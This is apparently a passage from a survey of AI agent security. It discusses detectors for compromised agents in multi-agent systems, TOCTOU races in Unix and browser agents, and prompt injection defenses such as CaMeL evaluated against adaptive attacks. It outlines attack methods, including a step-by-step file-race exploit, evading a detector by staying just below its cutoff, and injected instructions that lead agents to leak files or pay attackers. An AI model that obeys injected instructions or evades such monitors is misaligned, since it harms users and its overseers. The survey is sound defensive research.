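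| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | False positive rate, synchronous | False positive rate, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In asynchronous runs, G-Safeguard flagged 51 percent of compromised agents and 48 percent of honest ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether an agent was compromised. BlindGuard did worse, flagging 39 percent of compromised agents and 55 percent of honest ones.

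False alarms are harmful because both detectors isolate the agents they flag. Xu and colleagues found that G-Safeguard lowered the share of completed tasks from 96 to 68 percent on HotPotQA, where five specialized agents depended on each other's work.

The paper's abstract instead reports that graph-based detectors scored 0.72 in synchronous runs and 0.38 in asynchronous ones. The first figure is close to the mean for G-Safeguard alone, but the second matches the mean for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard together. If G-Safeguard's own means are used for both conditions, its loss is 0.28 rather than 0.34, which is still large, and AcMAS's lead over it in asynchronous runs is 0.50 rather than 0.55.

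Some of G-Safeguard's loss may come from a cutoff that no longer suits its scores. AUROC, which does not depend on a cutoff, is the probability that a detector ranks a random compromised agent above a random honest one, so 50 percent is chance. G-Safeguard's mean AUROC fell from 92 to 65 percent, which suggests that a new cutoff could recover part of its performance. BlindGuard's fell from 80 to 52 percent, so a new cutoff could recover almost nothing.

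### Did the timing cause the drop?

The results vary widely between runs. The F1 scores for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard have standard deviations of around 0.3, about as large as the drops themselves, and the paper does not give the number of runs. But the drop appears in every scenario and is nearly the same size each time, 0.27 to 0.29 for G-Safeguard and 0.23 to 0.24 for BlindGuard. Chance is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. The cause is probably something all the asynchronous runs had in common, though not necessarily the timing.

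Xu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were comparing rival detectors with their own. In their synchronous runs, G-Safeguard's mean AUROC was 92 percent, just below the 94 to 100 percent that Miao and colleagues found in their tests. BlindGuard's mean was 80 percent, within Miao and colleagues' range of 60 to 94 percent. These results give no sign that Xu and colleagues handicapped the rival detectors in the synchronous runs, but no similar check exists for the asynchronous runs.

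The paper does not specify whether Xu and colleagues retrained the two detectors on asynchronous runs. They mention that GNN-based detectors need full retraining to adapt, whereas AcMAS only needs a new average. If they reused detectors trained on synchronous rounds, the experiment shows what happens when an operator changes the scheduling but keeps the old detector, which is a realistic mistake. The result would then be good evidence that those trained detectors depend on synchronized rounds, but it would not show that a graph-based detector cannot learn to work without them.

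The agents' roles may have changed along with the timing. Xu and colleagues write that both modes used identical roles, but under their definitions, synchronous agents typically share a prompt, while asynchronous agents get prompts for specific roles such as coordinator or reviewer. A reviewer's messages differ from a programmer's, and BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard could flag an honest agent for reasoning in an unusual style. Specialized roles could therefore cause more false alarms even if every agent ran in synchronized rounds.

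HotPotQA provides some evidence that specialized roles do not explain the whole drop in G-Safeguard's F1 score, although one scenario is not conclusive. Its agents apparently had specialized roles in the synchronous runs too, since isolating agents in those runs also reduced completed tasks to 68 percent. The F1 score still fell by 0.28, as it did elsewhere.

AcMAS also changed between the two modes. In synchronous runs, it updates its prototype after every round, using the agents it has judged normal. In asynchronous runs, it keeps the prototype fixed. When Xu and colleagues turned off the updates in synchronous HotPotQA runs, the F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.87. AcMAS scored 0.93 in the asynchronous HotPotQA runs, which also had no updates. Xu and colleagues do not explain why a fixed prototype worked better in asynchronous runs, and the difference suggests that something besides timing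 changed.

Even if timing did cause the drop, it is unclear which feature of AcMAS protected it, because AcMAS both ignores the graph and replaces text with activations. A detector that compared the agents' texts without using the graph would help to separate the two. Miao and colleagues built one for another purpose by applying BlindGuard's scoring formula directly to the text embeddings. In their prompt-injection tests, its AUROC was slightly higher than BlindGuard's on a randomly connected system (78 against 75 percent) but much lower in a star, where every agent communicates through a central one (66 against 86 percent). Running this detector asynchronously would show how much of the drop comes from relying on the graph.

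Finally, the comparison measures detection rather than harm. Xu and colleagues report that G-Safeguard reduced the probability of a successful attack from 85–91 percent to 6–19 percent, depending on the scenario, but they do not give separate figures for the two modes. A detector that flags half the agents at random might stop many attacks while also stopping much of the work.

### What AcMAS assumes instead

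AcMAS does not assume shared rounds, but it makes other assumptions. It needs the model's activations, which a company does not get when it uses a model through another company's online service. Xu and colleagues argue that organizations often run open-weight models on their own computers for sensitive work, so AcMAS can protect agents that use these models. Each type of model also needs its own prototype, and Xu and colleagues did not test systems that mix several types.

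AcMAS also needs attack-free runs that resemble the work it will monitor. About 50 runs were enough when the task stayed the same. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from CSQA runs and tested it on InjecAgent, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Its F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.93 for a prototype built from the matching task. Changing the task reduced AcMAS's performance far more than losing shared rounds did.

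The F1 score understates how bad this failure is. If a third of the agents are compromised, a detector that flags every agent has an F1 of 0.50, higher than G-Safeguard's asynchronous score of 0.43. An operator who looked only at F1 might prefer the detector that flags every agent, even though it would shut down the whole system.

AcMAS can recover from a change of task. When Xu and colleagues added 200 attack-free InjecAgent runs to the original 100 CSQA runs, the F1 score rose to 0.86, and with 300 it reached 0.92. They estimate that replacing the old prototype with a new one would take 50 to 100 runs. But someone must first notice that the task has changed and know that the new runs are free of attacks.

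Xu and colleagues leave open how AcMAS would cope with an attacker who knows how it works. In synchronous mode, such an attacker could keep an agent's activations just below the cutoff and slowly pull the prototype toward them. Xu and colleagues consider this difficult because the attacker would have to avoid detection at every step over a long period. The fixed prototype used in asynchronous mode prevents this, but it cannot adapt to legitimate changes in the work. Miao and colleagues tested one simple attack designed to evade BlindGuard, in which a compromised agent imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard's AUROC changed by at most about 3 percentage points.

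### When the topology or the membership changes

Both graph-based detectors also depend on the topology, the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on four topologies. They appear to count attack success rates per agent, as Wang and colleagues do. The table shows the results for prompt injection on CSQA with GPT-4o-mini, with attack success rates at the end of the third round.

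| Topology | AUROC | Attack success rate, no defense | Attack success rate, BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 80% | 42% | 24% |
| Tree | 75% | 33% | 24% |
| Star | 86% | 50% | 22% |
| Random | 75% | 42% | 30% |

BlindGuard helped in all four topologies, but the reduction ranged from 9 percentage points in the tree to 28 in the star. In a star, a compromised central agent can mislead all the others, but it is easy to detect and isolate. Random connections let false information spread by several routes and make an agent's neighbors a less reliable guide to whether it is compromised.

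In a star topology, a detector can flag the wrong agent and still appear to succeed. In one case, the agents had to work out where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. A compromised outer agent sent a wrong answer to the center, and BlindGuard flagged the center, which was honest. Isolating the center still stopped the wrong answer from spreading, because the outer agents had no links to each other. In a random topology, the same mistake could have left other routes open.

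These tests use systems with different topologies, which are easier to handle than a topology that changes during a run. After testing G-Safeguard on several topologies and group sizes, Wang and colleagues wrote that they could "reasonably posit" that it would also handle constantly changing topologies. They did not test this, though it is plausible because a GNN applies the same rule to any number of nodes.

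Agents that create other agents are a common source of such changes. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, describe what happens when a parent agent a creates a child b:

A ← A ∪ {b}, E ← E ∪ {(a, b)}

The child joins the set of agents, A, and the link from its parent joins the set of parent-child links, E. The child may inherit all, part or none of the parent's memory, and may exist for only one task.

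Cai and colleagues demonstrated four kinds of weakness in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Child agents could inherit their parent's memory without restriction, including an attacker's instructions. They could use resources their role did not require. Their copy of the parent's memory could become outdated, and one child could shut down another without permission. The weaknesses also appeared with models from five other vendors, which suggests the fault lay in the framework rather than in a particular model.

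Cai and colleagues did not test detectors, but their findings suggest several ways a detector built for a fixed group of agents could fail. A new child agent has no history for G-Safeguard to embed. If G-Safeguard flags the parent at the end of a round and cuts its outgoing links, a child created earlier may still carry the attacker's instructions and pass them on through its own links. If a child shuts down another agent, that agent may just look idle. BlindGuard's limit of three flagged agents is too low once three compromised agents have created a fourth.

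Existing evaluations would seldom reveal such failures. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the membership is fixed before the run starts. In the other two, agents can create a limited number of new agents, all under a single administrator. Only 18 of the 44 report exactly how many agents took part. These figures do not show how often membership changes in deployed systems.

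Yang and colleagues point out that a claim about the share of compromised agents is incomplete unless it defines which agents count as members. For example, Xu and colleagues found that AcMAS performed well with up to half the agents compromised, and less well beyond that. Suppose four agents in a group of ten are compromised, and each creates one child that inherits its instructions. Eight of the fourteen agents, or 57 percent, are now compromised, although the attacker has not broken into any more of the original agents.

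## Agents that check a fact and act on it later

Timing can also cause errors when an agent works alone. The agent may read a price, reason for several seconds, and buy after the price has gone up. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old result.

### The file-permission race

The classic case comes from the operating system Unix, where some programs run with more privileges than the person who starts them. Since 1979, such a program has been able to ask the system, through a call named access, whether that person may read a file. In *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, Dean and Hu (2004) examine the gap between this check and the opening of the file. An attacker can exploit it as follows:

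1. The attacker asks the program to open notes.txt, a harmless file.
2. The program calls access, and the answer is yes.
3. The attacker deletes notes.txt and makes the same name point to a secret file.
4. The program opens notes.txt with its own privileges and reads the secret.

Dean and Hu proved that no combination of such checks is safe against an attacker who can always act at the right moment. The attacker puts the harmless file in place before each check and swaps in the secret one afterward, so the program never detects an inconsistency. A reliable fix that works on every version of Unix needs a new system call that checks and opens the file in one atomic operation, so nothing else can happen partway through.

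As a substitute, they proposed repeating the check and the opening k more times and confirming that the program gets the same file each time. An attacker then has to win 2k + 1 races. If the attacker wins each race with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability of about p^(2k+1). In one of their tests the simple attack worked 14 times in a million, so one extra round should have reduced the odds to about 3 in a quadrillion.

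The calculation depended on attackers losing some races. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues broke the defense in a 2005 reply, also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues explain the attack in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*. The attacker supplies a file name, a "maze", built to take the system a long time to follow. This gives the attacker time to track the program's progress and make every swap at the right moment. With p close to 1, extra rounds add almost no protection. Hu conceded that the reply had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme, although the theory was still valid.

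### The same race in an agent

An agent leaves far more time between checking and acting for something to change. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. The screen can change in that time without an attacker, since many web pages load advertisements and refresh prices on their own.

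Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of an agent with instructions to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. If the agent takes ten seconds to reason, the purchase might go like this:

- At 0 seconds, the agent reads the page, which shows a price of $500.
- At 6 seconds, while the agent is still reasoning, the price rises to $700.
- At 10 seconds, the agent clicks the purchase button because $500 was within the limit.

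Jiang and colleagues define the fault with two conditions:

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here s_c is the state of the page when the agent checks it, s_u is its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) is the button or value that action a refers to in state s. The second condition excludes harmless changes, such as an advertisement loading at the bottom of the page, which changes the state but not the effect of the click.

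*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a related flaw in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that could let a project's code run before the user had decided whether to trust the project. The flaw has since been fixed.

### TOCTOU-Bench and three remedies

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench to measure how often agents' plans leave a gap between checking a fact and acting on it. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those that need only one tool call, which left 66.

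They then went through the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand. A sequence counts as vulnerable if an earlier call reads something, such as a calendar, that a later call assumes is unchanged but that could change in between. By this rule, 56 of the 66 sequences were vulnerable. The count measures exposure rather than harm, because a sequence can be vulnerable even if a change is unlikely or would do little damage.

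Lilienthal and Hong tested three remedies on agents running GPT-4o:

- **Prompt rewriting** changes the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **State monitoring** uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o compiles in advance from the tools' descriptions. If the agent is about to complete a risky pair, the monitor halts it and alerts the user. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions, but only 14 percent of those the agent planned itself.
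- **Tool fusing** combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model no longer reasons between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, this shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

Together, the remedies reduced the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) containing a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83 percent of the 66. The combined test may have counted only the vulnerabilities the monitor flagged, since 14 percent of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12 percent of 66. If so, many more than 8 percent of the trajectories may still have been vulnerable.

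Of the three remedies, only fusing can remove the gap, and only if the service behind the tool performs the check and the action as one operation. Lilienthal and Hong call their fused tools atomic, but the remaining gap of 0.07 seconds suggests that the tools make two calls in quick succession, which only shortens the gap. Prompt rewriting can also shorten it by getting the agent to check again just before acting. Monitoring can stop the agent from acting after the gap but does not change the gap itself.

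### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents fail when a page changes. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine artificial pages, and they added five cases on real websites such as Amazon and Yahoo Finance. Some changes affect the layout, such as a pop-up covering a button. Others change data such as prices, or cause something like a one-time password to expire.

Seven of the ten open-source agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three passed the five layout cases but failed the remaining nine. Those three identify a button by its place in the page's code rather than by its screen coordinates, so a shifted layout does not redirect their clicks. This does not help when the button is the right one but the price has changed. The artificial pages changed on a schedule designed to expose the fault, so the results show that the agents lacked protection but do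 not measure how often they would fail in everyday use.

The researchers then added a safeguard to one agent, a sample application from OpenAI. While the agent plans, the browser records changes to the page's content and element sizes. If it has recorded any by the time the agent is ready to act, the software cancels the action and alerts the user. All 14 cases produced at least one failure in ten runs without the safeguard, and none did with it. A prompt telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

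The safeguard shortens the gap to about 0.13 seconds. In a stress test, attackers who guessed when to change the page succeeded two or three times in 1,000 trials, depending on their strategy. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot predict when the agent will finish planning. Dean and Hu made a similar assumption about their randomized delays, and it proved false.

A last-moment check can also stop an agent unnecessarily, for example when an advertisement refreshes, and it misses any change it does not monitor. Xu's version for desktop agents compares screenshots and open windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that used visible windows, but almost none that placed an invisible layer over a web page. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to monitor the screen and judge whether a change affects the agent's next action. Their system,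 which also interrupts outdated reasoning and shortens waiting times, raised a large model's success rate on 49 changing web tasks from 39.5 to 44.2 percent.

### Why a frozen test cannot find the fault

According to *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), evaluations of agents often pause the environment until the agent has finished reasoning. Pausing makes results easier to reproduce, because they don't depend on the speed of the model's server. But s_c then always equals s_u, so the fault cannot occur. An agent that rechecks the price before buying therefore scores no better than one that never does, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

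In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when the simulated world pauses while a model reasons. They had eight current models guide a simulated robot along 36 crowded city routes, once with the pause and once without it.

| Result | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it without a safety violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
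| Collisions per trip while reasoning | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions per trip while acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

Most of the extra collisions happened while the robot was waiting for a decision, so they are not TOCTOU faults in the strict sense. Outdated observations are more likely to have caused the collisions during actions, which nearly doubled. The instructions for the running world also encouraged shorter moves, so timing was not the only difference.

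The model with the fewest collisions also changed, from Inkling in the paused world to Claude Fable in the running one. Setting the models to reason for longer than usual raised the average number of collisions in the running world from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip.

A test for TOCTOU faults has to change a value after the agent has read it, and an environment left to run may change it too early. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which the value changes only after the application has shown the old one. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment whose location changed partway through. It succeeded in none of 16 attempts when the confirmation page gave no extra information, twice with a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and 15 times when the page showed the current location.

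In an insurance task, the same model checked the policy again without a reminder and succeeded in all ten attempts. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval and the clinic instructions did not, which may explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only one of ten attempts at the same task, so the wording is not enough for every model.

### What an atomic check costs

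Databases can close the gap between check and action with a conditional write, which changes a record only if a stated condition still holds at that moment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the database PostgreSQL. The tests used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, and had another program change the data just before the write.

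| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all attempts | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the safety conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

The separate check gave no protection because every change came just after it. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2 percent of all attempts with this method ended in an unsafe write, so an ordinary load test could easily miss the fault.

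The atomic methods add almost no delay, but they have drawbacks. A version check blocks a lot of safe work, because any edit to the record changes its version. Checking the safety conditions avoids this, but someone has to write them all down. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, such as a new job that needed the file the agent was about to delete, and the check blocked none of them. The version number must also come from the software that read the record. When the language model supplied it, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes gave a number different from the one in their input.

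Locking the record is another option. In the PostgreSQL tests, the lock lasted only for the final check and write. If an agent held the lock during several seconds of reasoning, other users would have to wait. Having the lock expire would let them through, but it could bring back the problem Kleppmann described.

These methods require cooperation from the service that holds the data. Some services accept conditional requests through HTTP's If-Match header, and Amazon's database DynamoDB accepts conditions on writes. Browsers do not let an agent freeze a page or make a click conditional on what the page shows. Jiang and colleagues propose adding such a feature. But if a shop can change the price on its own server without updating the page, only the shop can make the purchase conditional on the price.

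A gap can also remain when the data and the permission to change them are in different systems. Zheng and colleagues tested an agent that checked its permission with a separate service and then wrote to the database. In 9.1 percent of attempts, the agent no longer had permission when it wrote, but the write went through anyway. They suggest having the database verify a token from the permission service as part of the write, which requires changes to both systems.

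If a service offers no atomic operation, the agent can still check the result afterwards and try to undo a mistake. That may be enough for a calendar entry, but not for a nonrefundable plane ticket.

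## Prompt injection defenses tested on fixed attacks and fully specified tasks

Even if nothing changes while an agent works, the text it reads may come from an attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an agent asked to summarize the day's email might also forward a private file because one of the emails contained instructions to do so.

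The user in this case is honest, so a defense also fails if it makes the agent give up on the task, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Evaluators therefore measure both the attack success rate, which here is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of runs in which it completes the user's task.

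Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to language models, because they receive instructions and data in a single stream and natural language has no grammar that separates them.

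Detectors and filters, such as PIGuard, scan what the agent is about to read and remove anything that resembles an injection. Other defenses add reminders to the prompt or put markers around untrusted text. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in its data, as they did with MetaSecAlign. System-level defenses instead restrict what the agent can do, whatever the model has read. One example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025.

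### A run under CaMeL

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short plan like those CaMeL produces. The user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

1. A planner model sees the request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
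2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, reads the channel and labels its messages as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

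Suppose a message in the channel tells the agent to delete the user's files. The second model may be fooled, but it cannot delete anything, and the planner never reads its answer. The program has no deletion step, and no message in the channel can add one.

The attacker may still get the second model to return the wrong address, which is why CaMeL needs the policy. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples is a rule that allows direct messages only to trusted recipients. That rule blocks both the attacker's address and Bob's real one, because both came from the channel.

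*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents and defines the guarantee in terms of the agent's steps. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs but cannot add a branch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a matching result for values, showing that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the policy treats as trusted.

Neither result requires a model to resist persuasion, but both require that the agent act only through the interpreter and that the labels be correct. To prevent harm, the policies must also forbid the right actions. The user's request must be trustworthy too, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt as a gap in the design. If someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request, the labels are wrong from the start.

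For the agent to be useful, the planner must also be able to write the program before any model has read the data. It can do this only if the user's request determines what the agent should do.

### Requests that leave the action open

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested how much this matters. They sorted 57 tasks from AgentDojo, the test environment that also supplied the tasks for TOCTOU-Bench, into three classes:

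- In a fully specified task, the request gives the action and all its details, as in "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street".
- In a task with a parameter left open, the request names the action but the agent has to look up a detail. To pay the bill in a certain file, for example, it must read the amount and the payee from the file.
- In a task with the action left open, the request defers entirely to the content. One user asks the agent to do all the tasks on a to-do list on a web page.

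AutoDojo attacks an agent with a program that rewrites the injected text several times, using only the number of successes so far as feedback. These are the attack success rates for agents running GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Fully specified | Parameter left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
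| DataFilter (filter) | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent (system-level) | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT (system-level) | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE (system-level) | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Detectors and filters look for text that reads like an instruction to the agent. When the user has told the agent to follow whatever instructions are on a page, an attacker's request can look like ordinary page content.

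The last column covers only four tasks and 24 attack cases, so PIGuard's 54.2 percent is 13 successes. Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 12 such tasks and 114 cases. PIGuard's rates there were 5.5, 15.7 and 26.3 percent, in the same order. One of AgentDyn's three groups of tasks did not show the pattern, apparently because the agent took similar steps whatever the request.

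The system-level defenses kept attack success low in all three classes, but often by blocking the user's task as well. Progent derives a set of permissions from the request, and DRIFT derives a plan. If the request names no action, those permissions or that plan often allow the agent only to read. On AgentDyn, an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7 percent of tasks without an attack. It completed 18.3 percent with DRIFT and 6.7 percent with Progent. With ROPE, which blocks an action if a sensitive detail came from untrusted content, it completed 43.3 percent. ROPE is Ma and colleagues' own defense, so an independent test would be welcome.

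Ma and colleagues do not break down CaMeL's results by class. Across all the AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.7 to 26.3 percent. They did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive policies. Instead, they cite the AgentDyn paper's results, in which CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

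### Why a fixed plan cannot cover a to-do list

Before the agent opens the to-do list, the planner has only the list's location. It can write a program that reads the page and add branches for actions it can predict, such as sending an email if the list includes that task. But the email's recipient and text would then come from an untrusted page, so the policy must either block the email or allow it to go to an address taken from the page.

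Suppose the list contains "send Dora the agenda", and an attacker has added "send the accountant the payroll file". The user asked for everything on the list, so the request does not distinguish the two items. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defense for tasks of this kind, concludes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's when the request is simply to follow an email's instructions.

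Most requests are less extreme. A user might ask the agent to deal with a caterer's invoice and pay from the team account. This specifies the topic and the account but not the steps. *Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of the 45 tasks leave at least part of the plan to the content. With GPT-4.1, an undefended agent completed about 86 percent of the tasks without an attack and 20 percent under attack.

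CaMeL let no attacks through on this benchmark, but it completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1. In 574 runs, its policy blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, because the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the second model failed to extract the information the program needed.

In the terms used for consensus protocols, CaMeL keeps its safety but loses its liveness, as PBFT does when the network stalls. With a detector on the same kind of task, the agent keeps working but more attacks succeed.

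AgentDojo does little to reveal this. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way. *Trident* counts 20 tasks that depend on the data. *AgentDyn* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks because a defense can appear secure just by holding the agent to its first plan.

### What asking the user costs

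An agent can revise its plan after reading the data if it asks the user to approve any action that the original request did not clearly cover. Xiang and colleagues argue that some human input is unavoidable because even a perfect model could not resolve a truly ambiguous request.

FIDES, another system-level defense, hides untrusted values from its planner. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 3.3 percent of attacked ReplanInject runs on its own and 75.2 percent when it could ask the user for approval, which it did about 1.5 times per run. But an approved action no longer has to satisfy FIDES's policy, so the guarantee does not cover it. If the user approved every request, 6.0 percent of attacks succeeded.

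*Trident* tries to keep a guarantee while allowing the plan to change. Its planner never reads untrusted text, but it can put questions about the text to a second model, as long as each question has a fixed list of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among k options carries log₂ k bits. The administrator sets a budget of β bits for these answers and σ bits for messages about whether a step succeeded. For a given user request and fixed random choices, the paper proves that

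number of action sequences an attacker can choose among ≤ 2^(β+σ)

With both budgets at zero, the plan is effectively fixed and the attacker cannot change the sequence. As the budgets grow, both the agent and the attacker can adapt more. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for status messages, depending on the model. A total budget of 24 bits allows about 17 million sequences, so the bound alone gives little reassurance. The researchers set the budgets too high to take effect in their main tests, and they credit the results to the policies, the user's review and hiding the text.

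With approvals, *Trident* completed 54 to 74 percent of attacked runs, depending on the model, and asked the user for approval about once per run. It cost 10 to 24 cents per run, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 cents for an undefended agent. On the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take, it completed only 22 to 41 percent of attacked runs.

The researchers calculated attack success rates for two hypothetical users instead of testing real ones. No attack succeeded with a user who rejects every request that shows the attacker's action, and 3.4 to 4.8 percent succeeded with a user who approves everything. Real users would fall in between. Only 6 to 9 percent of requests showed the attacker's action, so a user would see more than ten legitimate requests for each dangerous one and might well stop reading them carefully.

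### Attacks that stay as written

Many evaluations of prompt injection defenses also assume that attackers will use the text in the benchmark. A static test uses attacks written before anyone chose the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and revises the attack. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier prompt injection benchmarks and found that all were static.

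The assumption that attacks are fixed is about the attacker, and it fails only when an attacker does something new. The assumption that the request determines the action is a true execution condition, because it can fail even when no one is acting maliciously, such as when a busy user writes "deal with this email" instead of spelling out the steps.

Testing a defense only on fixed attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate above 90 percent for most of the 12. The researchers gave the attacker ample computing power, as is usual in security research, so their results show what is possible rather than what a typical attacker would achieve.

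He et al. compared static and adaptive attacks on agents running Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The most successful static attack on each defense worked 21.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had looked strong in the static test, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50 percent of the time.

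Adaptation may not explain the whole increase. He et al. tested static attacks on 420 cases. To save money, they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose from cases known to be vulnerable. Those 40 may have been easier to attack by any method.

Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in AutoDojo by using the same 389 cases for both kinds of attack. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 0 to 28.0 percent against PIGuard and from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against DataFilter. The attacker had only six rounds of revision and did not know which defense it faced.

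Their static results also show how a defense can get credit for the model's own resistance. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases with no defense, so a defense that did nothing would still have had an attack success rate close to zero.

### The output filter that never leaked

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler situation, in which the attacker is the user. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into the instructions of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. An adaptive attacker then tried to extract them under nine configurations, one with no defense.

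Only the two configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the chatbot's instructions. One configuration used the filter alone, and the other combined it with all the other defenses. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

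A shorter test would also have made the five other single defenses look much stronger. None had failed completely after 25 rounds of ten attacks each, but all five did with more rounds, the first after 39 and the last after 277. A combination of all the defenses except the filter did better, with 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks.

The filter's perfect score shows that a simple check can reliably stop exact copies of secrets, but not that the secrets were safe. Both the filter and the program that counted leaks searched for exact matches, so a reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing that the paper recommends.

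The same filter would do little for the agents discussed above. An agent that pays the wrong account may not reveal any secret text.

### Where an architectural guarantee holds

The output filter and CaMeL both enforce a rule in ordinary code, which persuasive text cannot override. The AutoDojo results support this approach. Across five models, attacks on CaMeL succeeded in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and adaptive attacks did about as well as static ones. Rewording an injection does not change the steps of a program the planner has already written or the label on an address.

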